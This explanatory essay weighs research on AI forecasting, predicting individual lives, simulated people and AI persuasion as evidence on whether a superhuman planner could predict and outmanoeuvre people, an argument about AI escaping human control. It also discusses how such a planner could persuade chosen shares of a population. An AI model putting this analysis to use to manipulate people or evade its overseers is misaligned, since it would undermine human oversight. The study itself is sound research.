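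To do this, though, the opponent has to know the forecast. It could calculate the forecast itself if it knew the method and were able to carry it out, but a person facing a much more capable planner would probably lack both the knowledge and the ability. The theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young also concern players who all choose optimally, and people do not. These results do not rule out a superhuman planner that predicts people well while they are unable to predict it. They are more relevant to a contest between two AI systems of similar ability, or between an AI system and a government advised by another AI system.

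The opponent could also just see the forecast. Someone who reads that they are about to order tea can order coffee instead, without knowing how the planner made its prediction.

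## How predictable people have proved as AI systems improve

Most people never see forecasts of their own behavior, so they cannot deliberately defy them, and researchers can check how often the forecasts come true. These checks test the escape argument's second step, that intelligence reduces model error, where critics doubt it most. AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, and in written conversations they change people's opinions more than expert persuaders do. But predicting what a particular person will do has proved much harder.

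### Two measures of predictability

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast that gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the candidate wins and (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49, if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

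Suppose candidates in her position really do win seven times in ten. The forecaster who says 70 per cent will then average 0.21, and nobody with the same information can do better. In general, if an event has a chance *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

A better forecaster can reduce the second term to zero, but the first term, aleatoric uncertainty, remains until the forecaster learns something new about the case.

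In surveys and experiments, researchers often compare a model's accuracy with the noise ceiling, which is how often people repeat their own earlier answers. If people give the same answer 80 per cent of the time when asked again two weeks later, a model that matches 60 per cent of their answers has reached three-quarters of the ceiling.

The noise ceiling is a useful measure of how consistently people answer, but despite its name it is not a strict limit on how accurately a model can predict their answers. If someone answers "yes" at random 80 per cent of the time, they will agree with their own earlier answer only 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 per cent of the time.

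### World events

The ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were far more accurate than most. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. A program generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters were ahead of every AI system in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who was 91 per cent sure of every answer, and right 91 per cent of the time, would score about the same.

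In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' lead over AI systems on its benchmark at 0.017. That is roughly the difference between a forecaster who is 91 per cent sure and right 91 per cent of the time and one for whom both figures are 89 per cent. The institute expected AI systems to catch up in November 2026, with a plausible range from January 2026 to November 2027.

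AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on the database questions in May. On market questions, Cassi's system was now the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had earlier reported that superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Epoch AI explains that a score of 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

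The human scores in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The institute therefore has to compare superforecasters with AI systems that answered different questions, and it accepts that its method for doing so becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays the same. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

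Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions avoid the problem of the old baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus held one between January and April 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answered 99 questions about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for all six seasons of the contest so far.

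| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1 per cent less.

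Neither 2026 result is statistically different from zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better than the professionals or clearly worse. The professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by larger margins. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and better on numeric questions (3.47), although Metaculus warns that there were few questions of each type. Wilson reports that nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

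On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as what the price of Brent crude oil would be and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

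In the spring Cup, the best AI system came third. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company that built that system, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and coming first among hundreds takes some luck. The contests with professionals therefore give a better estimate of the margin between people and AI systems, which was close to zero in 2026.

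### Distant events and the effects of a plan

These results cover only short horizons, since the questions in the spring contest resolved within about four months and the Cup has a similar limit. Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks human judgment still has an edge when the event is years away, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore considerably extend how far ahead forecasts are useful, but nobody has measured how far AI systems extend it.

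A planner also needs to forecast what would happen if it took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were probably still behind the best superforecasters.

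Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a planner what an action would cause. For example, a forecast that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins could be accurate only because a weak economy leads voters to elect the opposition and then persists after the election. To test whether AI systems can forecast what an action would cause, researchers at the institute use the strategy game Freeciv, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

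Forecasters also have trouble with events that depart from past patterns. Astral Codex Ten says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which works well in most fields but badly in one changing this fast. A planner that meant to do something unprecedented would face the same difficulty.

### The prediction that AI would not pull ahead

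In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argued that both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error and that people are already close to the best possible performance.

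Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, as AI systems have caught up with trained people but have no clear lead over them. They were most confident about teams of people with simple automated tools. Most of the evidence covers a mix of subjects, so it is less informative about geopolitics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, that people are already near the limit, is harder to test. If people were near the limit, AI systems would match their scores and then stop improving. But AI systems that were about to overtake people would also match them at some point, so equal scores alone would not distinguish the two cases. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is much too small to show which is happening. Several more seasons in which the underlying models improved and the scores stayed near zero would be good evidence for a limit. The bots'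 large gains between mid-2025 and early 2026 make the prediction look less safe than when Narayanan and Kapoor made it.

### Individual lives

Forecasting tournaments mostly concern companies, governments and markets, whose behaviour combines the choices of many people. Predictions about individual lives have been much less accurate. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families. The data included almost 13,000 variables and followed each child from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

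The best models explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, explaining 20 per cent of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent, and explaining 5 per cent reduces it by 2.5 per cent. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods but tended to make their largest errors on the same families, which suggests that the methods were not the main problem.

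To find out what caused the prediction errors, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the surveyed families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divided the error into two parts. Learning error arises when a model has too few examples to find the true pattern, and a larger sample or a better algorithm can reduce it. The other part remains even if the model has learned everything the data contain about the outcome. It comes from events after the data were collected and from influences that the survey didn't ask about or measured only roughly.

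Lundberg and colleagues call this second part irreducible, but only relative to the data a forecaster has. A survey with better questions would remove some of it. Events after the child turned nine are a harder problem, because a planner would have to predict them too or wait for them.

Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, later used a much larger dataset, the health and employment records of about six million people in Denmark. They trained a neural network similar to those in language models on these records, then used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Its predictions were right about 78 per cent of the time, well above the accuracy of earlier methods.

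That figure is for a test group in which half the people died. Suppose 2 per cent of a population die within four years, and the model is right 78 per cent of the time for both those who die and those who live. Then only about one in 15 of the people it predicts will die would do so in that time. Such a model could be useful to an insurer with many customers, but it would be a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them.

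### Simulated people

Another way to predict individuals is to give a language model information about someone and ask it to answer as they would. The main results of three recent projects seem to conflict.

| Project | What it predicted | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (2024) | Survey answers | 85 per cent of the noise ceiling |
| Centaur (2025) | Choices in psychology experiments | About 64 per cent probability for the actual choice |
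| Digital twins (2025) | Answers in 19 new studies | Average correlation of about 0.2 |

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered questions from a long-running social survey in that person's place. The models matched about 69 per cent of people's answers, while people matched about 81 per cent of their own when they took the survey again two weeks later. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the paper's headline figure of 85 per cent.

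Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached 71 per cent of the ceiling, and the interview added 14 points. Much of the headline figure therefore comes from what people with similar backgrounds and politics have in common. The simulations were less accurate in economic games, in which people decide how to share money or whether to trust a stranger. Their correlation with people's real decisions was 66 per cent of the correlation between people's own decisions on the two occasions.

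*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. When predicting people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur typically gave about 64 per cent probability to the option they chose. Psychologists' own models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, gave about 57 per cent. Centaur was given each person's earlier choices in the same experiment. The choices were often between two options, for which random guessing would have given 50 per cent.

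The digital twins were language models that researchers supplied with people's answers to more than 500 questions. When Toubia and colleagues tested the twins on similar questions, they scored about 88 per cent of the noise ceiling, close to Park's figure. Peng and colleagues' *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) tested twins of this kind in 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the twins' answers and the people's. Detailed personal information helped the twins rank people against one another, but it did little to help them predict a given person's exact answers.

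The main reason for the difference is that a model can achieve a high match rate by predicting the most common answer. If 90 out of 100 people answer "yes" to a question, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone will match 90 per cent of the answers without identifying the other ten people. Doing this doesn't improve a correlation, which measures only how well the model distinguishes between people. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people, which is close to the worst results in the Fragile Families Challenge.

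The high figures are therefore encouraging for a planner who wants to predict how a population will answer familiar questions, but the correlation is more relevant to predicting how one person will react to something new.

### Changing people's minds

A planner may not have to predict people if it can persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI systems and humans persuaded 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation with a human or an AI system. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement in percentage points, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

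| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Still, no human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI systems' average.

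The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, more so than the number of accurate claims. The experiments give no sign that the AI systems won by better understanding the person they were writing to.

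Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with an AI system to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who wrote to the AI system gave about 21 pence more and those who wrote to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

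This is a real difference in behaviour, but it hardly tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called an experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity a weak test, because the cost was small and people often donate voluntarily. A test with a £1 bonus is weaker still, so their prediction about persuasion remains largely untested. The experiments do count against their reason for the prediction, because expert persuaders fell well short of the best possible performance, at least in writing and on questions of policy.

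### Why averages are easier than individuals

An AI system can reliably move average opinion without knowing how any one person will respond. Suppose a conversation with the system moves people an average of 13 points toward the position it argues for, with a standard deviation of 30 points. About a third of people will move away from that position or not move at all. But if the system talks to 1,000 people and their reactions are independent, the average change will almost certainly be between 10 and 16 points, because the individual differences largely cancel out.

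A planner can more reliably persuade some share of a large group than every member of a particular small one. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after writing to an AI system. If each opponent independently has that chance of changing sides, a planner who needs any 400 out of 1,000 opponents is almost certain to succeed. A planner who needs five particular opponents, such as the members of a committee that must be unanimous, will succeed only about one time in 40.

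The same thing happens in the reserve problem. Suppose the planner supplies 100 towns, each of which needs anywhere from 80 to 120 units, independently of the others. Supplying each town separately without ever falling short takes a margin of 20 units per town. If the planner can move supplies between towns and will accept a shortage about one year in 800, it can buy 10,350 units in total, a margin of 3.5 per town, without a better forecast for any single town.

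Errors need to be independent to cancel out. If a rumour makes people hoard in every town at once, need rises everywhere and the errors add up. Similarly, a poll of thousands of people can be wrong in every region if one group of voters is less willing to answer everywhere. Strategic and reflexive responses are especially likely to be shared, because many people react to the same plan.

### Getting closer to the ceiling and raising it

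A forecaster can make better predictions by using the available information better, which reduces the second term in the formula for the Brier score, or by getting more information, which changes *p* itself. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each event in a group an 80 per cent chance, for an average score of 0.16. A new source then lets the forecaster sort the events into those with a 95 per cent chance and those with a 5 per cent chance. The average score falls below 0.05, which the forecaster could not have achieved by reasoning better about the original information.

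Park's simulations show the benefit of new information fairly clearly, because the interviews improved the predictions while the language model stayed much the same. The tournament results combine this benefit with that of better reasoning, because AI forecasters reason better than they used to and also read far more than people can. Telling the Future reports that one system used election results published in Amharic by Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters to forecast the Pope's travels. A person could have found the same documents but would rarely have had the time.

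A more intelligent planner can therefore raise the limit on how accurately it can predict people, but only if it can gather information from the world. It may have to interview people, buy their data or watch them, which takes time or money and may put them on their guard. The limit can also fall. A model of how people spend may lose much of its accuracy in a recession, even if it was close to the best possible model the year before.

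No one knows how much further AI forecasts can improve. Hindustan Times suggests that AI forecasters may eventually reveal how much of the future is unknowable, because their progress would stop at that point. But a planner could mistake a temporary halt for a permanent one if all the systems it compared relied on the same news and public data.

### People who are trying to be unpredictable

Almost none of this evidence comes from people who knew someone was trying to predict them and wanted to prevent it. The Fragile Families parents answered the researchers' questions for years. Park's volunteers gave long interviews and had no reason to lie in them or to change their answers two weeks later. Most of the voters and officials in forecasting questions were unaware of the forecasters. In the persuasion experiments, the debaters were trying to beat the AI systems, but the people to be persuaded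 had volunteered for a paid study and had no reason to resist.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not reduce its effect. This is some evidence that awareness alone offers little protection. But readers can't tell from a label that the writer is working against them, and it gives them no reason to end the conversation.

Prediction markets are a little closer to a real contest, because the person on the other side of a bet loses money if the AI forecaster is right. The company FutureSearch made a 6 per cent gain on $100,000 between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI system disagreed with the market, according to Hindustan Times. A developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was one of the best results in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of what an AI forecaster can usually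 achieve. Most of these opponents can also only bet on an event, not change it to make the forecast wrong.

A direct test of whether people can avoid being predicted would pay them to defeat the predictor, show them how well it was doing and let them change their behaviour in response. Such tests exist mainly for simple games, where people are bad at randomising on their own but can flip a coin to choose their moves. Outside games, people could also withhold the information that the best predictions depend on, for example by refusing to be interviewed or by lying to the interviewer.
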